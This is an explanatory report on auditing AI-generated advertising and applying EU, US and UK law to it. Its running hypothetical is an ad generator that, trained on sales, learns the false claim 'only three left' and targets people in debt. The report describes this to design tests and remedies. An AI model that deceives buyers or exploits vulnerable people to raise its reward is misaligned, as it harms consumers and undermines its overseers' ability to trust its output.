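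### Testing a generator before and after training

A company could find out whether its own training causes deception by comparing the two versions of its generator as follows.

1. Write complete fact sheets for a wide range of products, including unflattering facts and some products that are plainly worse than their competitors. Fabrication is most likely where the truth sells badly.
2. Have both versions write ads from the same fact sheets, and label every factual claim as supported, unsupported or contradicted. The silicone watch case would be unsupported, and the 40-hour battery would be contradicted.
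3. Use enough ads. Detecting an increase in false claims from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,900 ads from each version, nearly eight times as many as El and Zou checked.
4. Ask readers what they now believe about the product. An ad can mislead without a false sentence, for instance by showing the lamp next to a battery that isn't included. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, found that measuring the listener's mistaken beliefs matched human judgments of deception better than existing measures did.
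5. If the generator receives information about the viewer, vary it while keeping the product the same, and compare the ads written for people in debt or with a history of compulsive buying with the rest. If it doesn't, check which ads the delivery system shows to those people. Report the results for each group, since an average would hide a problem that affects 2% of viewers.
6. Judge the ads with a model that took no part in the training, and check that model against people. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *NaiAD*, scored usefulness to the reader separately from the likelihood of a click, and used 684 responses rated by people to correct an AI judge's scores for tens of thousands of others.
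7. Report the change in sales and the change in false claims from the same training run, as absolute rates, and repeat the test after each new round. A single round may be too short for the problem to appear.
8. Follow the buyers for at least 90 days and compare refunds, complaints and repeat purchases between the two versions. If the new version sells more lamps but more of them come back, the extra sales may have come from promises that the lamp couldn't keep.

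## Auditing automated ad systems from outside

A company can test its own generator before and after training because it has both versions. An outsider has neither, and has to work backward from the ads. A complete audit would need six kinds of information:

1. every variant, including those that ran briefly or reached few people
2. who saw each one
3. how often each person saw it
4. what the platform optimized it for, such as reach, clicks or purchases
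5. how the ads changed over time
6. what people bought afterward, and whether they regretted it

The table shows how much of this an outsider can get from each of four methods.

| | EU ad repositories | Running ads as an advertiser | Test accounts | Ads donated by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants | In principle all, except the content of removed ads | The auditor's own | Those the accounts see | Those the volunteers see |
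| Who saw them | Totals by country | Totals by age, gender and place | Test accounts only | Volunteers only |
| How often | No | Average per person | Yes, for those accounts | Yes, for those volunteers |
| Optimization goal | No | Yes | No | No |
| Changes over time | Dates each ad ran | Yes | While the accounts run | While people take part |
| Purchases | No | Of the auditor's product | No | Rarely |

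### Public ad libraries

Article 39 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to keep a public, searchable database of the ads they show. Each entry must include the ad's content, the advertiser, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached. Meta's library has covered all ads shown in the EU since August 2023, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal analysis.

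The law doesn't require platforms to publish an ad's clicks, sales or optimization goal, or to say whether AI wrote it. It also doesn't mention variants, so if software assembles 12,500 versions of a lamp ad from its parts, it's unclear whether the ad library needs one entry or 12,500.

According to *The EU Digital Services Act*, when a platform removes an ad for being illegal or breaking its rules, the repository should no longer show the ad's content or who was behind it. This keeps the repository from republishing scams, but outsiders then can't read the ads most likely to be deceptive unless they saved copies earlier.

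The European Commission has found serious faults in two ad repositories. On December 5, 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. One reason was that X's repository was unreliable and not transparent enough for researchers to examine possible threats (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). A blog post, *European Commission hits Elon Musk's microblog X with 120 million Euro fine* (2025), puts the repository's share of the fine at €35 million. X had 90 working days to fix the problem, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

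In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and a way for researchers' software to query the repository. The Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in X's proposal for auditing the changes (EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026)). X has until about mid-January 2027 to make the changes, which will then be audited.

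TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments. The Commission opened proceedings in February 2024, issued preliminary findings against TikTok's ad repository in May 2025 and accepted the commitments on December 5, 2025, the day it fined X (European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on transparency in advertising*). TikTok promised to publish each ad within 24 hours, as it appears in users' feeds, and to add the advertiser's targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the people reached. The deadlines ranged from 2 to 12 months (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*), so the last fell due in early December 2026.

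The Commission's latest actions on Meta do not deal with the company's repository. On December 3, 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, millions of which had drawn billions of impressions in the EU (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). That finding is about how Meta assesses and reduces risks. The Commission has also accepted commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

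The rules may soon become more specific, because the Commission is preparing technical guidelines for ad repositories. It took comments until December 2, 2026, according to *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The guidelines would be a good place to settle whether each generated ad variant needs its own entry. Digital Policy Alert reports that a separate draft for political ads includes a common data format and is meant to work with the Article 39 repositories.

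The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, so it will need an ad repository too (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOSE*). It has to comply by the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

The DSA also requires platforms to pay for yearly independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the reports that the accounting firms EY and KPMG wrote on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covers two advertising rules, one banning ads based on profiling minors and the other banning ads targeted using sensitive personal data. A platform could obey both rules even if its ad generator makes false claims about batteries. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) concludes that the DSA has so far not made it clearer whether platforms'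 measures against harm from advertising work.

### Paired ads

Researchers can study how an ad delivery system behaves by buying ads on it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. They ran groups of ads at the same time, with the same audience, budget and bidding, and changed one thing within each group. All the ads in a group faced the same competition and the same people online, so any difference in who saw them had to come from that change.

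Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race. The researchers therefore used public voter records from North Carolina to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then estimate how many viewers belonged to each group from Facebook's report on where people saw an ad.

The content of an ad had a very large effect on who was shown it. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience over 75% male and a cosmetics ad reached one over 90% female, though both were open to all US adults. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

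The researchers tested whether software was analyzing the pictures by making them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Both sets of ads targeted all US users, but Facebook still showed the invisible "male" pictures to a clearly more male audience than the invisible "female" ones. Facebook was evidently classifying ads before anybody had responded to them.

The same thing happened with real job listings. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was as much as 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Budget also affected who saw the ads. The cheapest campaigns reached audiences that were over 55% male, while the most expensive reached audiences that were under 45% male.

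*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain the gender skew in who sees Facebook's job ads. It paired ads for jobs with similar requirements but different gender mixes in their workforces. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweler. All nine comparisons on Facebook showed a significant gender gap in ad delivery, in the same direction as the gap between the existing workforces.

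On LinkedIn, only one of nine comparisons showed a significant gap, and the researchers report that it ran in the opposite direction to what they expected. Chance alone would produce at least one significant gap in nine comparisons about 37% of the time. But the tests were small, with about 450 impressions of known gender for each ad, so they could reliably detect only gaps of nine percentage points or more.

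Imana and colleagues also changed the optimization goal on Facebook from conversions to reach. The gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. An auditor who doesn't know an ad's goal could therefore easily misjudge who saw it.

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann applied the method to colleges, pairing for-profit colleges with public ones. When the ads used neutral pictures, Meta showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users in all three pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in two. The skew grew when the researchers used the kind of pictures the colleges themselves use.

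The 2019 audit was a starting point for a US Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024). In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to adjust its bids for housing ads so that each ad's audience would more closely match the mix of people eligible to see it. If women account for half of the eligible impressions but receive 60% of the ad's impressions, the gap is 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 91.7% must have a gender gap below 10%.

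In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same ads with and without this system. The system narrowed the gaps, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. The target also counts impressions instead of people, so Meta could meet it by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women.

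The official reviewer could not have found the higher costs because it gets no cost data, runs no test ads and has no access to Meta's systems. The reviewer is a firm that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months it receives summary figures, recalculates the gaps and compares them with the targets. A regulator that asked platforms to report how often their ad generators make false claims could likewise end up checking the platforms' calculations without being able to check the ads themselves.

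Paired ads are the strongest method available to outsiders, but these studies used them to measure who saw an ad, not whether it persuaded anyone. The researchers also wrote the ads themselves. To audit a system that generates ads, they would have to let the platform write them.

### Test accounts and volunteers

Auditors can also examine the ads that viewers see, for example by creating test accounts that pose as different kinds of people. In an early study cited by Imana and colleagues in 2021, Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts set to female were shown fewer ads for high-paying jobs. They couldn't determine why, since competing advertisers might have caused the difference. Test accounts also take a lot of work, and most platforms ban them. A new account has no friends or purchase history, so a delivery system that targets compulsive shoppers would be unlikely to pick it.

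Real users have a history that ad systems can learn from. The Australian Ad Observatory, a university project, recruited about 2,000 volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads in their Facebook feeds. This kind of data donation captures ads missing from a platform's own library and lets researchers link ads to what volunteers disclose about themselves. But an extension on a computer misses ads on phones, and people who volunteer for research are probably not the easiest to exploit.

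Auditors would also need a large sample to reliably find a personalized ad. If one person in 10,000 sees a particular variant, a hundred test accounts have about a 1% chance of finding it. Two thousand volunteers have about an 18% chance, if they are typical users, but a single sighting wouldn't show that the variant was part of a pattern.

### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA could fill most of the gaps. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. The detailed procedure has applied since October 2025. In principle, researchers could ask for every variant of an ad, along with its optimization goal and sales, and for the results of the platform's own randomized experiments. With that data, they could compare old and new ads on a larger scale than any outside advertiser could afford.

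The platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers also have to know what to ask for, which is hard when the company hasn't said whether it trains its generator on sales. The right covers only data, so researchers can't use it to run the generator on their own fact sheets.

### An audit of generated ads

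An outside team could combine these methods in one audit of whether optimization makes a platform's ads less truthful:

1. Choose 20 cheap, harmless products and write a complete fact sheet for each. Include some mediocre ones.
2. Give each fact sheet to three new advertiser accounts, run by cooperating shops. One optimizes for reach, one for clicks and one for purchases. Keep the audience, budget and dates the same.
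3. Have the platform's tools write a first batch of ads for each account, and save it before anyone sees an ad.
4. For twelve weeks, have each account generate and run 30 new ads a week. Give the tool the previous results wherever it accepts them, and don't edit the ads.
5. Save every variant weekly as viewers see it, with its settings, impressions and audience. In the EU, look up a random sample in the public repository. If 300 out of 300 are there, probably no more than about 1% of the variants are missing.
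6. Remove anything that identifies the account, goal or week, and shuffle the ads. Two raters check each one against the fact sheet for false claims and against a fixed list of pressure tactics, such as invented deadlines. A third settles disagreements.
7. Compare the three goals over the last four weeks, and compare each with its first batch. Count impressions as well as ads. If 1% of the ads are false but they get 3% of the impressions, the delivery system is favoring them.
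8. Tell buyers what was false and offer refunds.

Detecting a rise in false claims from 1% to 2% takes 16 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.01², or about 2,400 ads for each goal. The design produces 2,400 in its last four weeks (20 accounts × 30 ads × 4). This is a minimum, and the requirement would rise to about 4,000 if raters wrongly marked 1% of truthful ads as false. Ads from the same account will also resemble one another. A correlation of only 0.01 between them would make 2,400 ads equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones, so adding products would help more than adding ads for the same products.

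The reach accounts are a control for changes unrelated to the accounts' results. If Meta released a model more prone to false claims in week six, false claims would increase for all three goals. If they increased only in the accounts that optimized for clicks or purchases, the optimization would be the likely cause.

But this comparison would miss a generator that learns from all advertisers at once, because the reach accounts would use the same model. The only sign would be a rise in all three groups, which could have other causes. Repeating the audit each year with the same fact sheets would at least show the trend.

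The purchase accounts may also produce too few sales for the platform to learn from. If each account runs 30 ads with 1,000 impressions per ad each week, it would sell about 15 items a week at the lamp's rate of 5 sales per 10,000 impressions. At a click-through rate of 2%, it would get 600 clicks. Finding no increase in the purchase accounts would therefore be weak evidence about a large advertiser with thousands of sales.

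### Cost, access and secrecy

If 1,000 impressions cost $10, running all 21,600 ads would cost $216,000. Imana and colleagues spent close to $5,000 in 2021. A sensible first step would be a smaller version to test only for a rise from 1% to 5%, which would need about 300 ads per goal and cost roughly $27,000. Imana and colleagues suggest that platforms give auditors a discount, but note that ordinary advertisers might then pose as auditors.

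Platforms can use their terms of service to stop an audit. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers after they collected ads from volunteers' browsers, saying the collection endangered users' privacy. X has now agreed to stop using its terms to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. The audit above avoids scraping, but a platform could still suspend 60 new accounts that advertise the same 20 products, since scammers do this too.

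Personalization would weaken even an audit that the platform allowed. If the generator wrote a new ad for each impression, the advertiser's reports might not list them all, and the auditor would again depend on volunteers. Outside auditors can also detect lies far more easily than they can detect honest ads becoming more persuasive. They can check an ad's claims against a fact sheet, but measuring a change in persuasion requires purchase data that only the platform has.

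Platforms have good reasons not to publish everything, most obviously privacy. Data that a researcher collected through a Facebook app in the 2010s ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, without users' knowledge. The auditors' own methods show that even apparently harmless totals can reveal a lot. Ali and colleagues worked out the racial makeup of an audience from reports on location. Imana and colleagues got around LinkedIn's rule against showing the size of audiences under 300 by making overlapping queries and subtracting the answers.

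Security is a good reason not to publish every ad variant with its clicks and sales. Platforms use this kind of data to train reward models, and scammers could use it to train their own. It seems better to publish the variants but give the clicks and sales data only to vetted researchers.

Imana and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to published figures. Noise of about 10 either way could hide whether one person clicked and still leave a total of 1,000 clicks accurate to about 1%. But if 12 compulsive shoppers bought after seeing one variant, the published count could be anywhere from about 2 to 22, and an auditor would most need to examine small groups like this.

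## Applying the law on manipulation to automated ads

Suppose the lamp seller uploads accurate facts, including that the warehouse holds 5,000 lamps, and asks a platform to write the ads and get as many purchases as possible. The generator writes several hundred variants, 40 of which include the false claim that only three lamps are left. Those variants sell well, so further training makes the claim more common. People who are behind on their debts respond to it best. The delivery system has no record of anyone's debts, but it has data on what people browse and when they buy, and from this it learns to show the claim mostly to people in debt. Nobody instructed the software to make false claims or target these people, and nobody at either company has noticed that it does.

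### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned a short list of AI practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The platform provides the system and the seller uses it, so authorities could pursue either.

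The table applies the non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* to the lamp ad and a second ad. The second ad came about in the same way and falsely tells people in debt that an expensive loan is available only until midnight.

| Element | $30 lamp | Expensive loan |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive technique, for (a) | Yes, unless the false claim was incidental | Yes, unless the false claim was incidental |
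| Exploiting a listed vulnerability, for (b) | Arguable | Likely, if the platform knew |
| Material distortion of behavior | Probably | Probably |
| Significant harm | Probably not | Probably |

Under the guidelines, false information counts as a deceptive technique if it has the effect of deceiving people, even if the platform didn't intend it to. The European Commission specifically includes systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance, for example through reinforcement learning. The platform's best defense is an exception for generative AI that "incidentally" produces false information, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The first false claim of "only three left" may well have been incidental, but that is much harder to argue once training has made the phrase common because it sells. The best evidence would be how often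 the generator makes the claim before and after training, which only the platform can easily measure.

Authorities don't have to prove that any particular shopper changed their mind. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law that requires only that a practice be likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, or in this case an average member of the targeted group. For highly personalized ads, an authority can look at specific individuals instead. The average-consumer test isn't statistical. Suppose each of the 40 variants gets 100,000 impressions, and the one with the false stock claim makes 60 sales instead of 50. The platform could argue that changing 10 decisions in 100,000 is only a minor influence, but the false claim still deprives shoppers of information they need to decide whether to wait.

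The case against the lamp ad probably fails because the harm is too small. An authority would consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and losing $30 is worse for someone who can't pay the electricity bill. But the Commission also writes that the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, and that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. Selling many people unnecessary lamps probably doesn't add up to one significant harm, though a single unaffordable loan could be one. One of the Commission's examples of exploitation is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in serious financial trouble. So an optimizer that has learned the same kind of lie for both products could break Article 5 when it sells loans but not when it sells lamps.

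For Article 5(1)(b), an authority would also have to show that the system exploited a listed vulnerability. Under the Commission's guidelines, over-indebtedness may count, but loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it. The Commission adds that accidental bias from training data is not automatically exploitation, but becomes so if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a difficult economic situation, is aware of the likely harm and doesn't correct it. Because this test depends on what the company knows, it gives platforms a reason not to find out who their ads work on.

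Targeting based on a wide range of ordinary facts, such as someone's phone model or how much they travel, also falls outside the ban. A delivery system may use thousands of such facts, none of which would by itself show that a person is in debt. Cohen (2023) criticized a draft of the Act for treating vulnerability as a trait of groups, when manipulative AI is powerful because it finds the weaknesses of individuals.

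The Commission didn't intend Article 5 to cover most advertising. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarizes the Commission's position that personalizing ads with AI isn't inherently manipulative if it complies with Article 5, data protection law, consumer law and the DSA. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that complying with those other laws can help a company show that it complies with Article 5. An older EU directive bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* mentions, but a message like "only three left" isn't subliminal.

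### EU consumer law and the DSA

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 offers a much simpler case against the lamp ad. Its Article 6 bans false information about a product's availability if this is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The ban applies even without intent or significant harm. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it, as the hotels had guaranteed, but the hotels then broke the agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held that an ad that meets the test for misleading consumers is unfair, whether or not the trader took proper care. It is therefore no defense for the lamp seller that a model wrote the claim. The directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf, which arguably covers a platform that writes the seller's ads.

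Debt hardly matters in this analysis, because the claim would mislead anyone, but it does matter when everything in the ad is true. An ad with the line "Treat yourself tonight and pay in four parts" may be accurate and still work mainly on people who can't afford a lamp. The directive gives vulnerable groups extra protection, but the vulnerabilities it lists are infirmity, age and credulity, not debt.

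The DSA's ban on profiled ads protects only people the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. Its ban on targeting with sensitive data covers data about traits such as health, religion and political opinions, but not debts. If the delivery system had found compulsive shoppers instead, a lawyer could argue that it was using health data, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait also count as sensitive.

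The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks from their services, including their ad systems. The Commission's preliminary finding on Meta's scam ads is based on this duty. The duty fits the lamp case better than the targeting rules do, because it covers the whole system instead of one ad. However, the platform makes the first assessment of its own risks.

### Political advertising

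EU rules are stricter for political ads. Under a regulation that has applied in full since October 10, 2025, political ads need a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor and explains any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target these ads online only if they collected the data from the people concerned and those people explicitly consented to this use. The same conditions apply to software that uses personal data to optimize the ads' delivery. If the optimizer were advertising a candidate instead of lamps, it could not target people in debt without their consent, though it could still test 400 wordings on a general audience.

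Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU before the deadline. Meta blamed complex rules and legal uncertainty. TikTok had banned political ads years earlier. Campaigns that obey these bans have therefore lost access to the largest ad optimizers in the EU. A campaign can still try to pass off a political ad as an ordinary one, and if it succeeds, viewers see neither the label nor the sponsor's name.

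### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

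The proposal would make the lamp case easier to prove. The current directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair explicitly includes false time limits but not false stock levels. The proposal would ban dark patterns (designs that trick people into decisions), including false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Nobody would then have to show how a blacklisted claim affects the average consumer. However, the ban concerns the design of online interfaces, and a sentence in an ad on someone else's platform may not count as part of one. If it doesn't, the general rules on misleading claims, which the proposal keeps, would still apply.

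The proposal would also extend the definition of vulnerable consumers to people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that being vulnerable is apparently no longer enough. Serious debt could qualify for the first time, but only if it impairs judgment. An ad optimizer can also profit from people whose debts worry them without impairing their judgment.

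The proposal wouldn't specifically ban targeting people in debt. The Commission's 2025 public consultation listed advertising that exploits people's financial challenges as an example of a problem, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). The Council of the EU also supported action against personalization that exploits vulnerabilities. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on such ads, but the proposal omits it, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out. Article 12 covers only minors and sensitive data, mostly extending the DSA's rules beyond platforms. Article 13 protects vulnerable adults only from harmful personalized prices. A seller could therefore break the law by charging a shopper it knew was vulnerable more for the lamp, but not simply by targeting that shopper with the ad.

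### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and if it would matter to their decision. When an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A false claim that there are "only three left" is deceptive by this standard, even if no one intended to mislead buyers.

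A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, so this rule could cover ads for cheap lamps, which Article 5 of the AI Act probably doesn't. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held Neovi, an online check service, liable because its software had created and delivered checks for fraudsters without properly verifying who owned the accounts. A platform whose software writes and delivers false ads is in a similar position, except that Neovi had received many complaints and this platform hasn't noticed any problem.

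The FTC has limited power to enforce these rules. It usually can't fine a company for a first offense, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of winning refunds. In December 2025 the FTC also set aside the order from its 2024 case against Rytr, which it had accused of offering a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews from very little input.

A platform facing a private lawsuit or a state case would probably invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The law doesn't protect anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The platform would argue that its generator is a neutral tool that works from the seller's material. But the seller gave the stock as 5,000, and the generator produced the false part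 of the ad.

Some court rulings support the view that Section 230 doesn't cover such a claim. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), an appeals court denied protection to an advertising network that had helped develop its affiliates' deceptive content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a federal judge let an Australian businessman go ahead with a lawsuit over scam ads that used his image, because the two sides disputed whether Meta's ad tools had contributed to the ads. When the Supreme Court heard a case about recommendations in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might not be protected, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

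Even if the platform is responsible for writing the false claim, Section 230 may protect its decision to show the claim to people in debt. Appeals courts disagree on whether a platform's recommendations are its own speech. The Second Circuit protected them in 2019, but the Third Circuit did not in 2024. Without Section 230's protection, a platform is still liable only if the plaintiff proves that it broke a law. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects platforms that host their users' content, but its recitals exclude information that the platform itself provides.

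Some states don't let companies blame the software. Under Utah's 2024 AI law, a company accused of violating consumer law can't defend itself by showing that generative AI made the statement. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. New York has required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers since June 2026. This would apply if the lamp ad showed a realistic invented person in bed, but shoppers still wouldn't know how many lamps were left. State limits on political ads also raise constitutional problems. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive AI election content, one because of Section 230 and the other on free speech grounds.

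The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules have applied since April 2025, may fit the lamp case best. The rules ban misleading statements and recognize that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, which could include debt. Vulnerability counts only if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on the vulnerable group, and a platform with purchase data can foresee far more than a lamp seller. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025 it began investigating whether the retailer Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when they were supposed to.

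### Small effects without an author

"Only three left" is an easy case for consumer law because a single document proves the claim false. Measuring the claim's effect on sales is harder. Each variant made 10 extra sales, which is about how much two similar ads would differ by chance, so an authority that examined one variant couldn't tell the effect from chance. If it could compare all 40 variants with 40 similar honest ads, it would find 2,400 sales from the variants and 2,000 from the honest ads, a gap of about six standard errors. The people who were harmed can't make this comparison because each of them saw one or two ads and bought one lamp.

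Now suppose no variant contains a falsehood. The optimizer has found that some people in debt respond to "you deserve this", others to the offer of paying later, and others to seeing the ad at midnight. Each raises sales by 2%. At 5 sales per 10,000 impressions, it would take about 80 million impressions of each version to detect one such effect reliably. A court would find nothing wrong with these ads under a law about the content of messages, and would find only a few unnecessary lamp purchases under a law about harm.

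Laws that depend on intent do no better. Texas's AI law, for instance, bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. In the lamp case, none of the people involved meant to exploit anyone. The seller supplied the facts, the platform's engineers chose purchases as the reward, the generator wrote the sentence, and it was selected based on shoppers' responses.

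The average-consumer test has a similar weakness, because it depends on how a typical person would respond to an ad that the system chose for someone who isn't typical. It's also unclear what a typical person should be expected to know about these systems. EU Law Analysis (2025) asks whether reasonably careful consumers must suspect a commercial motive in everything an AI model tells them, including an apple pie recipe.

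Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, the law could hold companies responsible for choosing a training reward that makes lies likely, without having to find someone who intended them. The law already does this to some extent, through the duty to reduce systemic risks and the AI Act's provisions on whether a provider foresaw the harm and tried to prevent it.

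### Possible remedies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. A label may help people who would otherwise mistake an invented person for a real one. But if most ads carry the same AI label, shoppers can't use it to pick out the false ones. Domínguez de Olazábal objects more broadly to remedies that leave people to protect themselves. For addictive features, the proposed Digital Fairness Act mostly requires an off switch, which she fears will become another cookie banner. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

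The same choice arises when regulators limit what an ad system may optimize. A regulator could forbid platforms to reward a generator for sales to people who show signs of serious debt. To comply, platforms would have to work out who is in debt, and so profile the people the rule is meant to protect even more. The Commission's proposal avoids this by not requiring traders to collect extra data about vulnerability. In *Eine verpasste Chance*, Dachwitz (2026) sees online tracking and the trade in personal data as the underlying problem, and the proposal doesn't protect consumers from either. Less tracking would make people in debt harder to find, but honest sellers would also reach fewer of the people who want a lamp.

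Under a much narrower limit, generators could mention stock levels or deadlines only when these come from the seller's live records. This would cost little, and it would have prevented the claim "only three left". But it would only stop lies that somebody has anticipated, and the optimizer would continue to search for other phrases that increase sales.

A duty to test would catch a wider range of problems. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organization, recommends making fairness by design part of the professional care that the law expects of companies. For an ad generator, this could mean testing for deception before and after each round of training. A lamp seller could not run these tests, so the duty would have to fall on the platform. The duty would also counter the incentive in the AI Act guidelines not to look for problems, because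 failing to look would itself be a violation.

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE (2026) opposes prescriptive design requirements and longer blacklists because it expects them to duplicate existing rules and lead to conflicting interpretations. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok also told the Commission that existing EU law addresses these harms. They are right about false claims such as "only three left", which are already illegal. Their argument is weaker for accurate ads that work mainly on people in debt, because current rules barely cover such ads. Existing law also works only if authorities can find violations, which is often impossible when they see one ad variant at a time.

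Platforms could keep a record of every ad variant, along with its reward, its results and a summary of who saw it. These records wouldn't prevent any harm by themselves, but they would make it possible to add up effects that are too small to detect one by one. A billion text ads of 1,000 characters each would take up only about one terabyte. For videos, a platform could keep the instructions that produced them and a small sample of the files. To protect privacy and security, only regulators and vetted researchers should get the full records.

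Platform liability holds responsible the company that chooses what the ad system is rewarded for and has all the results. The usual objection is that platforms would block harmless ads or withdraw tools that small businesses depend on, as Google and Meta withdrew from political ads in the EU. Sellers might also supply false facts and then blame the generator. One way to limit both problems is to make the platform liable only for factual claims that its software added. If a seller reported 5,000 lamps in stock and the software wrote "only three left", the seller would be responsible for the stock figure and the platform for the claim that only three remained. This rule seems fair and fairly easy to apply, but it wouldn't cover an ad system that exploited people in debt using only accurate facts from the seller.

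## Deciding whether ad performance is a warning sign of dangerous AI persuasion

A risk indicator is a measurement that people watch for early warning of a dangerous capability. Ad results could serve as one because platforms already collect billions of them from real shoppers. Their value as a warning depends on how similar persuading someone to buy a product is to changing their politics.

### Why ads might give the first warning

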